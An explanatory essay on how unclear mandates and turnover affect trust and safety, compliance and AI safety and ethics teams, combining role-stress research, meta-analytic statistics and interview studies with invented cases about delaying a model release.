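# How ambiguous mandates and turnover affect AI safety and trust teams

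## What safety and trust teams do, and what a mandate contains

Companies that run online platforms or build AI models employ specialists to find out how their products could hurt people and to limit the harm. Some review posts, some write rules, some check that the company obeys the law, and some test AI models before release. Their work often informs important decisions that they have no clear authority to make. Suppose a safety test produces a worrying result five days before an AI developer plans to release a model. The engineer who designed the test has left, nobody still at the company knows how seriously to take the result, and it is unclear who may delay the launch.

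Whether a company holds a release over a safety concern depends partly on the safety team's mandate and partly on turnover. The mandate is the work the company has assigned to the team, along with the powers and resources it has given the team to do that work. Turnover is the departure of people from their jobs, by choice or not, and employers usually report it as a share of staff per year. If the mandate is vague, nobody knows whether the head of safety can hold the release. The head of safety also may not know whether a test result justifies holding it if the person who designed the test has left.

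### Who does the work

Content moderators review posts, images, videos and other material against a platform's rules, and can remove an item or suspend an account. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical moderator at an outsourcing firm as reviewing hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and having to memorize complex rules that change often. Many of these firms' moderators work in lower-wage countries, so the person applying a rule may work for a different company, and in a different time zone, from the person who wrote it. Inside the platform, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles*, moderators usually belong to an operations department, which also manages outside vendors, trains reviewers and checks quality. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes continuous coaching, periodic checks on decisions, and specialized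 teams for the worst material, such as child sexual abuse.

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a company's rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. Moderation is the best-known part of this work, but *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) points out that most people in the field are not moderators. They include policy staff who decide what a platform allows, data scientists who estimate how much forbidden material is still up, engineers who build detection tools, and investigators who trace networks of abusers. They work at social media companies, marketplaces, dating apps and makers of smart-home devices, and their job titles vary with the business.

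The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *About Us* puts the field at more than 100,000 professionals worldwide. It gives no method or breakdown, and any such count depends heavily on which jobs it includes. Blackwell notes that Meta alone reports 40,000 people in safety and security combined. The association's own list of trust and safety work includes legal compliance and safety-focused machine learning, which another company might assign to a different department. The association's *What We Do* adds that the work has no set career path and no playbook. Blackwell's history helps explain why. Companies tend to form these teams in the middle of a crisis, sometimes with founding members who have never done the work before. A team that starts by handling an emergency may never write down its powers.

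Compliance officers check that an organization follows the law and its own rules. They turn legal duties into procedures, train staff in them, test whether people follow them and keep the records that regulators may ask to see. At a platform, some of this work is responding to law enforcement requests. The association describes staff who assess whether a request is valid, reconcile it with the law and the platform's terms of service, and handle urgent cases in which somebody is in danger. Lawyers do related work, but mainly advise on legal risk. Compliance officers have one advantage over most trust and safety staff because much of the standard they apply comes from outside the company.

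AI safety teams work at AI developers, where they study, test for or reduce harm from the models themselves. Some members do red-teaming, which *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes as deliberately attacking a model to find out what it will do wrong. Others build safeguards or write the assessment that managers read before approving a release. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to do part of this job, by assessing and mitigating "systemic risks". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission's examples of these risks: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 has a chapter on safety and security, which CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called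 the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies to a small group of companies, because it concerns only the most advanced models on the EU market, as the experts who led the drafting explain in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

The four kinds of work often overlap. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager advice on hiding an eating disorder. A moderator may see the conversation first, because a parent reported it. Trust and safety staff are responsible for the rule that the answer broke. A compliance officer has to work out whether the law requires the company to notify anyone, and the AI safety team has to find out whether the model would give other teenagers the same advice. Each of them could reasonably claim the case or assume that someone else is handling it.

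### The five parts of a mandate

The first part of a mandate is its scope, which sets out the products, kinds of harm, and stages of a product's life that the team covers. In the chatbot case, a clear scope would at least establish which team has to handle it.

A mandate also contains decision rights, the power to approve, delay or stop something rather than only advise on it. In a friendly company, where people mostly take good advice, the difference becomes clear when the safety team objects and nobody else agrees. Yoo and colleagues examine which decisions each role on a technology team controls, and find that the answers are less tidy than an organization chart. Product managers are responsible for a product's direction, but they have to persuade engineers and designers over whom they have no formal authority. How much authority they have depends on how formally the company has defined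 their role. Data scientists set the threshold at which a system acts, such as the risk score at which the software flags a case. Features that engineers consider expensive often drop out of the plan without anyone formally deciding against them, and presumably safety tests can too.

Resources are the people, money and computing power that the team can use without asking, as well as time and access. A team with the right to review every model can make little use of it if each model arrives two days before release. The reporting line determines who hires, evaluates and can dismiss the head of the team. Some engineering organizations, worried about the influence this gives managers, have set up a technical authority, an engineering office that sets and waives safety requirements and does not report to the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

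The measure of success is how others will judge the team, and it's probably the hardest part of a mandate to write. Good safety work often results in nothing happening, which is harder to count than launches. If a company leaves the measure out, its managers will still judge the team, and they may well use whatever number is at hand.

A company can publish an impressive safety policy and still leave most of a team's mandate undefined. This may lead to a gap between the company's stated policy and what it does or achieves, which organizational researchers call decoupling.

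### One job description, written twice

Here is an invented advertisement for a head of AI safety:

> As Head of AI Safety, you will champion the responsible development of our models. You will work with research, product and policy teams to drive our safety strategy and ensure that safety considerations inform major launches. The role suits someone comfortable with ambiguity, and it has high visibility with senior leadership and all the support it needs.

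This mandate leaves unclear how to handle Thursday's test result, although it reads well enough that a good candidate might accept it. The new head believes "inform major launches" allows her to hold the model, while the head of product thinks her email on Thursday evening has already informed the launch. The model is an update of an older one, so it may not be a major launch at all. The new head wants three engineers to repeat the test over the weekend, but she has to borrow them from the team whose release she is questioning. She can write to the chief executive, with whom she has high visibility, but she reports to the head of research, whose bonus depends on the release date. The head of research will also rate her year in December, and neither of them could say beforehand whether a delayed launch would count for or against her.

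The second version fills in each part.

| Part | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "our models" | Every model the company trains, including updates and models for internal use only, from the first training run until withdrawal. Abuse by users belongs to the head of trust and safety. |
| Decision rights | "inform major launches" | May delay any release by up to 14 days, giving reasons in writing. Only the chief executive may overrule the delay, also in writing, with a copy to the board. Advises on research priorities but does not decide them. |
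| Resources | "all the support it needs" | Twelve posts, a reserved share of computing power, and access to each model at least 21 days before its planned release. |
| Reporting line | "high visibility with senior leadership" | Reports to the chief executive and meets the board's risk committee four times a year without other managers present. The chief executive needs the committee's consent to dismiss the head. |
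| Measure of success | none | Serious problems that outsiders find after release and that testing should have caught; the share of tests complete before the release decision; whether a colleague who did not write a test can run and interpret it from the record. Launch dates do not count. |

Under this mandate, the head of the team signs a delay on Thursday afternoon, and her staff repeat the test on the team's own computers. The departed engineer's notes, which someone else has already tried out, explain what the test looks for and which past results were false alarms. The chief executive can still release the model on Tuesday, but the board will receive a copy of the decision that names who made it.

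The second version also has problems. It doesn't establish whether the test result is real, so the head may lose two weeks to a false alarm. A team that gets credit for finishing its tests has some reason to prefer short ones. In practice, it will also be hard to separate faults in the model from abuse by its users, as it was with the chatbot.

A clear mandate does not guarantee power. If a mandate says "The head of AI safety advises the chief executive, who alone decides on releases", the role is perfectly clear, but the head of AI safety cannot delay anything. A company that wants to fix a mandate has to decide separately how precise it should be and how much power it should give.

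### A role as other people's expectations

Even a strong and precise job description is only one of the messages that a new head of safety receives. The social psychologist Kahn and his colleagues built a theory of jobs around this fact in their 1964 book *Organizational Stress*, and Caplan (1971) describes the theory in *Organizational Stress and Individual Strain*. A role consists of the expectations that other people have about what the holder of a post, the "focal person", should do. The people who hold and communicate these expectations are "role senders", and together they make up the "role set". What each of them communicates is the "sent role". Role senders care what the focal person does because their own rewards partly depend on it, and they back their expectations with rewards and penalties.

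For the invented head of safety, the role set includes the chief executive, the head of product, her own engineers, the board's risk committee and perhaps a regulator. If the chief executive signed the 14-day rule but sighs whenever the head of safety mentions it, the sigh is also part of the sent role. She may understand these people's expectations differently from how they meant them. Caplan distinguishes the actual work environment from the one a person perceives, and a clearly written mandate does little for someone who has never seen it.

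Role ambiguity is uncertainty about these expectations. A person in the job does not know what some or all of the role set want, how far her authority goes or how they will judge her, so she cannot predict which actions will be rewarded and which will cause trouble. The first advertisement would create this uncertainty almost immediately. How much ambiguity harms performance and how often it leads people to quit are empirical questions.

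Role conflict means facing expectations that cannot all be met. The difference, as QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a guide from a US center on the child-welfare workforce, puts it, is that ambiguity comes from too little information and conflict from too much contradictory information. Kahn and colleagues distinguished four kinds:

- In intra-sender conflict, one person makes incompatible demands. The chief executive wants every model tested in full and no release date moved.
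- In inter-sender conflict, the demands come from different people. The head of product wants the model out, while a regulator wants another month of evidence.
- In inter-role conflict, membership of one organization clashes with membership of another. The head of safety also sits on an outside standards committee, which expects her to share what her employer expects her to keep secret.
- In person-role conflict, the job clashes with the holder's own values, for instance when the company asks her to sign a safety statement that she considers misleading.

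A better job description fixes ambiguity more easily than it fixes conflict. If a company wants the same person to speed up launches and to question them, the job itself contains the conflict, and clear wording only makes it easier to see. Safety staff are also prone to these problems because of their position in the organization. Most of the safety jobs described above fit Kahn and colleagues' description of "boundary positions", whose holders deal with people in other units or organizations and often lack formal power over them.

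Role overload is having more work than the time or resources allow. Caplan distinguishes quantitative overload, where a person has the right skills but too many projects, from qualitative overload, where the task is beyond her skills however long she has. He also describes how ambiguity can lead to overload. Someone who can't tell what others want may do more than anyone asked in the hope of satisfying everyone, and can never be sure of having finished. For example, the first head of safety might well end up reviewing every minor update because nobody told her which ones matter.

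Caplan borrows the psychologist James Miller's list of how people and organizations respond when too much comes in at once. They skip some of it, make mistakes, let a queue build up, attend only to certain types of input, judge more coarsely, pass work to others or leave. For a review team, that could mean skipped tests, a backlog, a rough "low risk" label on models that nobody examined closely, and eventually resignations. Caplan counts most role conflict as a form of overload, because competing demands use up the same hours. The remedies still differ, because more engineers would help an overloaded team but not a team head who has contradictory orders.

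### Leaving, and what leaves with people

In a resignation, the employee ends the job. In a dismissal, the employer ends it, usually over the person's conduct or performance. In a layoff, the employer ends it because it no longer wants the post or can no longer pay for it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts every employee who leaves the payroll during the month as a separation. Its *JOLTS Establishment and Firm Size Data* (2019) classes voluntary departures as quits, groups layoffs with dismissals because the employer initiates both, and puts retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to other locations under "other separations". Grouping layoffs with dismissals hides a difference that matters for a safety team, since a company will usually look for a successor after a dismissal, but after a layoff no one may be responsible for the work.

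A reorganization moves, merges or splits teams. It can break up a group that has worked together for years without anyone leaving the organization, so the change does not appear in a count of departures. Tenure can mean time in the organization or time in the current job, and a reorganization can make these very different. An employee of ten years may have only three weeks' experience in their new job. Outsourcing also hides turnover, because the platform's own turnover figure does not change when a moderator leaves a vendor.

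In all these cases, a company risks losing institutional memory, which is knowledge of past decisions, the reasons for them and who knows what. It resides in people, records and routines. For the Thursday test, the records might contain the code and last year's scores, and a routine might require two people to run every test together. But the engineer may have been the only person who knew why the alarm threshold is set where it is and what happened during the two false alarms.

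Records can also be inadequate when no one has resigned. Yoo and colleagues mention an AI tool for suicide prevention that the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired without documenting the lessons learned. Whoever builds the next one can find out that the old tool existed, but may have to work out again what was wrong with it.

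## How unclear roles affect performance and decisions to leave

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people with unclear roles, like the invented head of safety, do worse work and leave sooner. Their studies have covered nurses, salespeople, managers and many other workers. People with unclear roles are clearly less happy at work and somewhat more likely to want to leave. The link with performance is surprisingly weak, at least when someone else rates the work.

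### Measuring ambiguity

Most of this research relies on a questionnaire that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970. Employees mark how true each short statement is of their own job. According to QIC-WD, six statements, such as "I know what my responsibilities are", measure ambiguity, and eight, such as one about receiving incompatible requests from two or more people, measure conflict. McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a ten-item adaptation, includes statements on how sure people feel about their authority and about how the company will evaluate them for a raise. These two statements come close to covering decision rights and the measure of success.

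Each answer in the adaptation gets a score from 1 to 7, with the ambiguity statements scored in reverse, so marking "I know exactly what is expected of me" as very true adds 1 point for ambiguity and marking it as very false adds 7. After her bad week, the head of safety might score 6 on authority, 7 on evaluation, 6 on expectations, 5 on responsibilities and 4 on whether she divides her time properly. Her total of 28 out of 35 would count as high, although McGraw Hill labels its cutoffs arbitrary.

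She would have scored much lower on her first day, because she felt certain of her authority, but she was wrong about it. The questionnaire measures what an employee perceives, so it doesn't detect a disagreement between two people who each feel sure.

Researchers have also argued about whether the questionnaire measures ambiguity and conflict as two different things. Rizzo and colleagues found that managers' answers separated into the two. Critics replied that the two sets of statements overlap and that the questionnaire's format produces some of the pattern in the answers. In *The measurement properties of the role conflict and role ambiguity scales*, Smith, Tisak and Schmieder (1993) checked the individual statements in three diverse groups of workers and could tell ambiguity and conflict apart in all three. They considered the evidence of bias from the format weaker than critics had argued.

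### Averaging the surveys

A survey of this kind usually produces a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. By the early 1980s, researchers had published so many correlations, with such different results, that reviewers disagreed about what they showed. In *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, Jackson and Schuler (1985) collected about 200 articles and combined the results of the 96 that reported both a sample size and correlations.

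The first step was to average the correlations from different samples, giving more weight to larger ones. If the correlation is .40 in a survey of 50 nurses and .15 in a survey of 200 engineers, the weighted average is (50 × .40 + 200 × .15) / 250, or .20. Across 25 samples with 4,974 people, the weighted average correlation between role ambiguity and "propensity to leave", an employee's inclination to quit, was .18.

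Jackson and Schuler then corrected the average for two flaws that make correlations too small. The first is unreliable measurement, since random noise in people's answers hides part of any real relationship. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. With reliabilities of .89 and .88, this raises .18 to about .20. The second flaw is restricted range. If the people surveyed all have about equally clear jobs, any link between clarity and something else will look weak. Jackson and Schuler estimated the typical restriction from 19 studies and adjusted for it, which raised the figure to .29. Most of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about how much ambiguity varies among workers in general.

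Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. The square of .29 is .084, so ambiguity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's inclination to leave. Without the corrections, it would account for about 3%.

| Outcome | Correlation with ambiguity | Share of variance | People surveyed | Correlation with conflict |
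|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −.46 | 21% | 10,489 | −.48 |
| Commitment to the organization | −.41 | 17% | 2,890 | −.36 |
| Propensity to leave | .29 | 8% | 4,974 | .34 |
| Performance, rated by the employee | −.37 | 14% | 1,312 | −.03 |
| Performance, rated by others | −.12 | 1.4% | 3,320 | −.11 |
| Performance, objective measures | −.10 | 1% | 1,330 | .02 |

*Corrected correlations from Jackson and Schuler. The number of people refers to the ambiguity column.*

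Suppose a company splits its staff into two equal groups, one with clearer roles than the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means that about 59% of the group with less clear roles are more inclined than average to leave, compared with 41% of the other group. For performance as rated by others, the correlation of −.12 means that about 54% of the group with less clear roles get below-average ratings, compared with 46% of the other group, a difference that a manager would struggle to notice in a team of twelve.

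The correlations also vary a lot between settings. Jackson and Schuler estimated that, after allowing for chance and measurement error, the correlation between ambiguity and propensity to leave had a standard deviation of .17 around its average of .29. If the variation follows a bell curve, the correlation is between .12 and .46 in about two-thirds of workplaces. The lower correlations tended to come from samples that mixed many kinds of jobs, so the link within a single occupation may be stronger than .29.

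### Why the link with performance is so weak

Employees with unclear roles rate their own work as worse, but unclear roles correlate only weakly with lower ratings from managers and lower sales. Jackson and Schuler could not rule out a correlation of zero for the objective measures, which include sales volume, profits and numbers of publications.

The employees may know something their managers miss. But their low self-ratings may also explain why they call their roles unclear. Jackson and Schuler cite a 1975 experiment in which Staw varied the feedback people received on their performance. Those who thought they had done poorly were more likely to describe the situation as ambiguous. The self-ratings are therefore weak evidence that ambiguity harms performance, and ratings by others are probably a better guide.

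The figure of −.12 may still understate the harm in a job like head of safety. A manager who has never decided what the job is for can't rate performance in it very accurately, and inaccurate ratings would hide some of the damage. Jackson and Schuler also suspect that ambiguity does more harm in jobs that depend heavily on other people than in jobs done mostly alone, and several studies gave this some support. Safety staff usually need other teams' cooperation to get anything done. But all of these samples predate trust and safety and AI safety teams, so applying the results to those teams takes some guesswork.

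Laboratory studies found clearer effects. Shalit's 1977 review of 75 of them found that people performed better in less ambiguous situations. Outside observers judged the ambiguity, which avoids the problem that Staw found. But most of those studies made the task itself unclear, such as how to solve a problem, rather than people's authority or what was expected of them. A safety engineer can know how to run a test without knowing who will act on the result.

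A later meta-analysis by Gilboa and colleagues (2008) found a stronger link. QIC-WD summarizes the finding as a moderate negative relationship between role ambiguity and job performance, and a modest one between role conflict and performance.

### A larger meta-analysis and a misread percentage

Sawhney and colleagues (2026) drew on far more evidence. *A meta-analytic review of 60 years of role stressor research*, published in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior*, combines 515 studies from 1964 to 2024 and covers role overload as well as ambiguity and conflict. Press accounts differ on the number of participants. Perspectives on Leadership's *Not all workplace stress is created equal* gives nearly 788,000, and HRD's *Workload isn't the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, which includes an interview with Sawhney, gives nearly 800,000. People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour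 report* gives nearly 80,000, which is probably missing a zero.

Ambiguity, conflict and overload were associated with different kinds of harm. Ambiguity was the most important for task performance, work engagement and "citizenship" behavior, which means helping in ways the job does not require. Conflict was the most important for burnout and intention to leave, and overload for negative emotions and physical symptoms. In the HRD interview, Sawhney says ambiguity damages performance because an employee who doesn't understand what to do can't do the job, while an overloaded employee can ask for help or a later deadline.

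Citizenship behavior is important in safety work. When four teams could each leave a case to the others, as with the chatbot, someone has to step in without being told to. If ambiguity makes people less willing to do this, unclear mandates both create cases that no team owns and reduce the number of people who would volunteer to handle them.

Perspectives on Leadership correctly reports that ambiguity accounts for more than 80% of the *explained* variance in task performance. Ambiguity, conflict and overload together explain some of the differences in performance between employees, and 80.7% is ambiguity's share of that portion. The figure excludes differences that the three stressors don't explain, such as those due to skill, experience and luck. HRD overstates the finding when it reports that ambiguity is responsible for 80.7% of the decline in task performance and 69.7% of the drop in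 engagement. HR Dive does the same when it calls ambiguity the reason why productivity "tanked".

The portion can be very small. For two stressors, researchers can calculate it from three correlations:

R² = (a² + c² − 2 × a × c × b) / (1 − b²)

In Jackson and Schuler's figures, performance rated by others has a correlation of −.12 with role ambiguity and −.11 with role conflict, and ambiguity and conflict have a correlation of .42 with each other. Together, ambiguity and conflict therefore explain about 1.9% of the variance in rated performance. If ambiguity accounted for 80.7% of that, it would explain about 1.5% of the variance. The total explained may well be higher in the newer and larger set of studies, but a share like 80.7% only compares the stressors with each other.

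People with ambiguous roles often have conflicting ones too, which makes it harder to tell how much of the explained variation ambiguity and conflict each account for. Relative weights analysis estimates how much each factor contributes when factors overlap. *Are They Created Equal?* applied this method to job demands, job resources and intention to leave.

The overlap between ambiguity and conflict matters a great deal for decisions to leave. With Jackson and Schuler's figures for propensity to leave, the same formula gives about 14% of variance explained by ambiguity and conflict together. Conflict alone explains 11.6%, so ambiguity adds less than three percentage points. Some people who seem to want to leave because their roles are vague may instead want to leave because two managers give them contradictory orders.

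### Wanting to leave and leaving

Most studies ask people whether they intend to leave, because actual departures take longer to observe. Jackson and Schuler found only three studies with data on actual turnover, two of which supported a link with role stress.

Intentions to quit predict departures only moderately well. A meta-analysis by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) found a correlation of .45 between intending to quit and quitting, which means intentions account for about 20% of the variance in quitting. People who want to leave may go years without finding a better job, and contented employees may leave when a competitor makes them an offer.

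If ambiguity affects quitting only by making people want to quit, its correlation with actual departures should be roughly the product of the two correlations, .29 × .45, or .13, which is less than 2% of the variance. This is only an approximation, because ambiguity could also work in other ways, such as making people perform badly enough to be pushed out. The estimate fits reasonably well with *Surveying the forest* (Rubenstein, Eberly and colleagues, 2017), which combined studies of what predicts voluntary turnover. QIC-WD describes the links it found with both ambiguity and conflict as modest.

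Even a modest correlation can matter to an employer. Suppose a department loses 20% of its staff each year, and the correlation between ambiguity and leaving is .13. About 24 of every hundred people with less clear roles would leave in a year, compared with about 16 of every hundred with clearer ones. Few managers would ignore eight extra departures per hundred people, although the harm depends on who leaves and what they know. The calculation also assumes that unclear roles cause the departures, which the surveys are poor at establishing.

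### Whether ambiguity is the cause

Nearly all of the surveys in Jackson and Schuler's meta-analysis were cross-sectional, meaning they collected all their answers at a single point in time. The person who rated the role usually also rated her satisfaction and her intention to leave. An employee who is unhappy for some other reason may give negative answers throughout, and the survey will then show a link between an unclear role and wanting to quit.

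*Impact of role conflict and job stress on turnover intention*, a survey of Korean physician assistant nurses, found a correlation of .60 between role conflict and intention to leave. That amounts to 36% of the variance and is far above Jackson and Schuler's average. But the survey's measure of role conflict also included ambiguity, work overload, lack of ability and lack of cooperation from others, so it was close to a measure of job problems in general.

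Some questionnaires even measure ambiguity twice. Jackson and Schuler point out that a popular measure of job tension includes being unclear about "the scope and responsibilities of your job". Researchers who correlate this measure with role ambiguity are partly correlating ambiguity with itself, and they find higher correlations than those who ask about physical symptoms such as poor digestion.

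Commitment to an organization could also be a cause of role clarity rather than a result of it, since committed employees may make more effort to find out what others expect of them. People who never get clarity may also leave early, so those who remain would have clearer roles on average than the group they joined with.

Experiments and studies that follow people over time are more convincing. Jackson and Schuler found three studies that questioned the same employees twice, and all three supported the view that ambiguity and conflict come before dissatisfaction. In a 1957 experiment, Smith planted a silent member in groups playing twenty questions. These groups were less satisfied and performed worse than groups without a silent member, even when the experimenter had warned them that the person was always quiet. The experiment shows that not knowing what to make of someone else's behavior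 can hurt a group's work, although a silent stranger is not much like a vague mandate.

*Time versus nature* (2025) surveyed 101 full-time workers ten times over a year. In an analysis of several stressors together, workers with more ambiguous roles were less engaged. Intention to leave was not significantly linked to ambiguity or role conflict, but it was to "illegitimate tasks", which employees feel they should not have to do. The study was small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and its result for conflict disagrees with the much larger meta-analysis by Sawhney and colleagues.

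There is fairly good evidence that role ambiguity lowers satisfaction and engagement. The evidence that ambiguity by itself makes people quit is weaker, because the link shrinks when researchers account for other stressors. An unclear mandate could still contribute indirectly to people leaving. If nobody has defined a safety team's scope, other departments may hand it work they don't want, and contradictory demands are harder to refuse without a document that settles them.

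### What makes a role clearer

In Jackson and Schuler's analysis, role ambiguity was lower where employees received more feedback from other people (corrected correlation of −.58), took part in decisions (−.55) and had written rules and procedures (−.49). It was also lower under supportive managers and, to about the same degree, under managers who gave clear direction. Most of these figures come from the same kind of survey as the results on satisfaction and leaving, so they have the same weaknesses.

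Written rules had hardly any link with role conflict (−.11), which supports the earlier suspicion that better wording does little for someone with contradictory orders. Jackson and Schuler cite research by Organ and Greene in which formal rules increased conflict among employees with strong professional norms, because the rules and the norms demanded different behavior. For example, a precise confidentiality rule may make a safety researcher's job clearer but increase her role conflict if she was trained to publish alarming results. Jackson and Schuler advise organizations to make their rules consistent with such norms.

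The evidence on participation is better, because Jackson tested it in a field experiment. She changed how much say hospital nursing staff had in decisions. The change was weakly linked to ambiguity and conflict after three months and moderately linked after six. Jackson argues that people who take part in decisions learn what others expect of them, which reduces ambiguity, and can influence those expectations, which reduces conflict. If the benefit generally takes about six months to appear, a team reorganized twice a year may never see it.

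New employees have the most to learn about what others expect. In *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, Bauer and colleagues (2007) combined 70 samples of newcomers. The results generally supported a model in which a company's onboarding and the newcomer's own questions lead to a clearer role, more confidence and acceptance by colleagues. In the model, these in turn affect performance, satisfaction, commitment, intention to remain and turnover. The findings matter particularly for teams with high turnover, because many members are new at any time and the people who could explain the job may have left.

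Time in a job seems to reduce role ambiguity only slightly. The corrected correlation between tenure and ambiguity was −.16, and even that may be partly because people who remained unclear about their role left.

Sawhney recommends onboarding that explains what the employer expects, regular feedback instead of an annual review, and short check-ins, perhaps five minutes a month. This advice is sensible when the manager knows what is expected but has not told the employee. In the invented company, neither the head of safety nor the head of research knows whether a delayed launch will count against the head of safety. A check-in between them would reveal the problem, but only the chief executive could solve it.

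The standard questionnaire may not be enough to find the problem. QIC-WD suggests starting with the scores and then asking staff about the statements that scored worst. The follow-up helps because existing questionnaires, Jackson and Schuler complain, give a general impression of a job without identifying which relationship is unclear. For the decision about a release, it would probably be more useful to ask the heads of safety and product separately who can delay the release, and compare their answers.

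Some companies try to hire people who don't mind unclear roles. The invented advertisement, for example, asked for "someone comfortable with ambiguity". Some people may well cope better than others. Jackson and Schuler describe two studies that found some evidence that role stress does less harm to the job satisfaction of more able employees, but they found little support overall for the idea that personality changes how people react. The main exception was the need for achievement. People who badly want to succeed reacted more strongly to unclear and conflicting roles than others did, as did people with the impatient, competitive "Type A" pattern of behavior, though to a lesser extent. An AI company that recruits ambitious people and gives them a vague mandate may therefore be hiring the people most likely to be bothered by it.

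## How unclear mandates limit AI ethics teams inside technology companies

Several groups of researchers have interviewed people who work on AI ethics, which companies often call responsible AI, to learn where in a technology company an unclear mandate causes problems. Surveys of nurses, salespeople and managers can't show this. People who work on AI ethics look for unfair, opaque or otherwise harmful behavior in their employer's AI products and try to persuade product teams to fix it. Their work overlaps with AI safety and with trust and safety, and some interviewees belonged to trust and safety teams.

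*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) calls people in these roles "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project is responsible for it across departments, even if others do much of the work. The researchers interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California. Nearly all of them said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, and their employers seem to have created the jobs before deciding what they involved. Interviewees struggled to say where ethics belonged, since the legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design departments all did something close to it. It was also unclear whether an ethics owner should report to an executive focused on the company's internal work, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. The measure of success was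 undecided too, and when ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual performance reviews.

### Three sets of interviews

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Only 15 interviewees had an official role in responsible AI. The other 11 did the work in addition to their official jobs, and more than half of the 26 worked on it alone.

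For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff, while four worked in machine learning and had no ethics role. The smallest company in the study had about 6,000 employees.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers at eight US companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They included people who had left AI ethics work within the previous three years, because layoffs were common and a study of current staff would have missed those who lost their jobs.

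The interviews are useful for showing how a concern gets lost, but they can't establish how common a problem is, because the samples are small and were recruited largely through contacts and recommendations. They may also overrepresent frustrated people. On the other hand, some of the worst stories may be missing, since Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

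### Ten weeks before a launch

Suppose a company sells software that transcribes and scores job interviews. Ruth, a member of its AI ethics team, hears from a disability charity that the software garbles the answers of people who stammer. The company plans to release a new version in ten weeks. Everyone she talks to agrees that the problem sounds serious. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also found their coworkers mostly agreeable, but less so when they needed something from them.

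An ethics team without a clear mandate may have no product of its own and no right to examine other teams' products. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed one person whose team had its own managers, engineers and designers but no responsibility for any product, so it had to find products to work on. The people who agreed to work with ethics teams were often those who happened to care about ethics and had time to spare. Even then, the ethics team might get only limited access. One interviewee described product teams that didn't let ethics staff use the customer interface, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect the system's outputs. Model documentation was often incomplete, and sometimes nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left.

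When nobody has agreed at what stage an ethics team should join a project, it joins whenever someone remembers to involve it. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that every recent project had started at a different stage, with different access and support, even though the company's practices were fairly established. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they reviewed a product at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. But product teams often consulted them after training a model, when acting on the same suggestions meant rushing to meet the deadline.

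Ahlawat and colleagues found firms that had solved this problem by requiring an AI ethics review before release, alongside reviews of privacy, accessibility and security. Interviewees said such reviews began as optional, with ethics staff chasing product teams to take part, and became compulsory once executives backed them. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance. At Ruth's company the review is still optional, and the transcription team has skipped it.

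With four weeks left, Ruth finds that the new version gets 15% of words wrong for applicants who stammer and 5% for everyone else. An engineer asks her what number would be acceptable, and she doesn't know. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees faced a similar question whenever he recommended a fairness tool. Engineers wanted to know whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, but no law or company policy set one.

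The product team has its own measures, such as revenue and monthly users, and its members' careers depend on those measures. One intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that it would lose more money by leaving its system alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and some thought misleading measures were worse than none. Many of the volunteers on one team couldn't work out how to describe their work for the team in their performance evaluations.

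Ruth's other problem is that people who stammer are a small share of applicants. In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, staff found it hard to justify work on small groups because managers judged projects by how many users they reached. Many ethics staff therefore described their concerns in terms the product team already used. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. This approach suits Ruth's case fairly well, since a transcription error is plainly a defect, but it suits other cases badly. Ahlawat and colleagues use the phrase "minimum viable ethics" for what remains when staff can get action on little besides legal risks, product quality and public relations crises. One product manager told them there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it hurt the product's results and addressed no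 near-term legal risk.

Ruth now asks the product manager to postpone the release by a month, and he refuses. She could appeal to his superiors, but a former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Even with a formal review, the team may lack the power to delay a release. At a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist joined a major project three months before its release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

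Still, the same scientist thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also saw their job as supplying good analysis for someone else to act on. They have a point, since someone whose only job is to prevent harm has little reason to weigh the downsides of a delay. But advice is of limited use unless the decision-maker has to hear it in time and respond to it, and Ruth's product manager doesn't have to do either.

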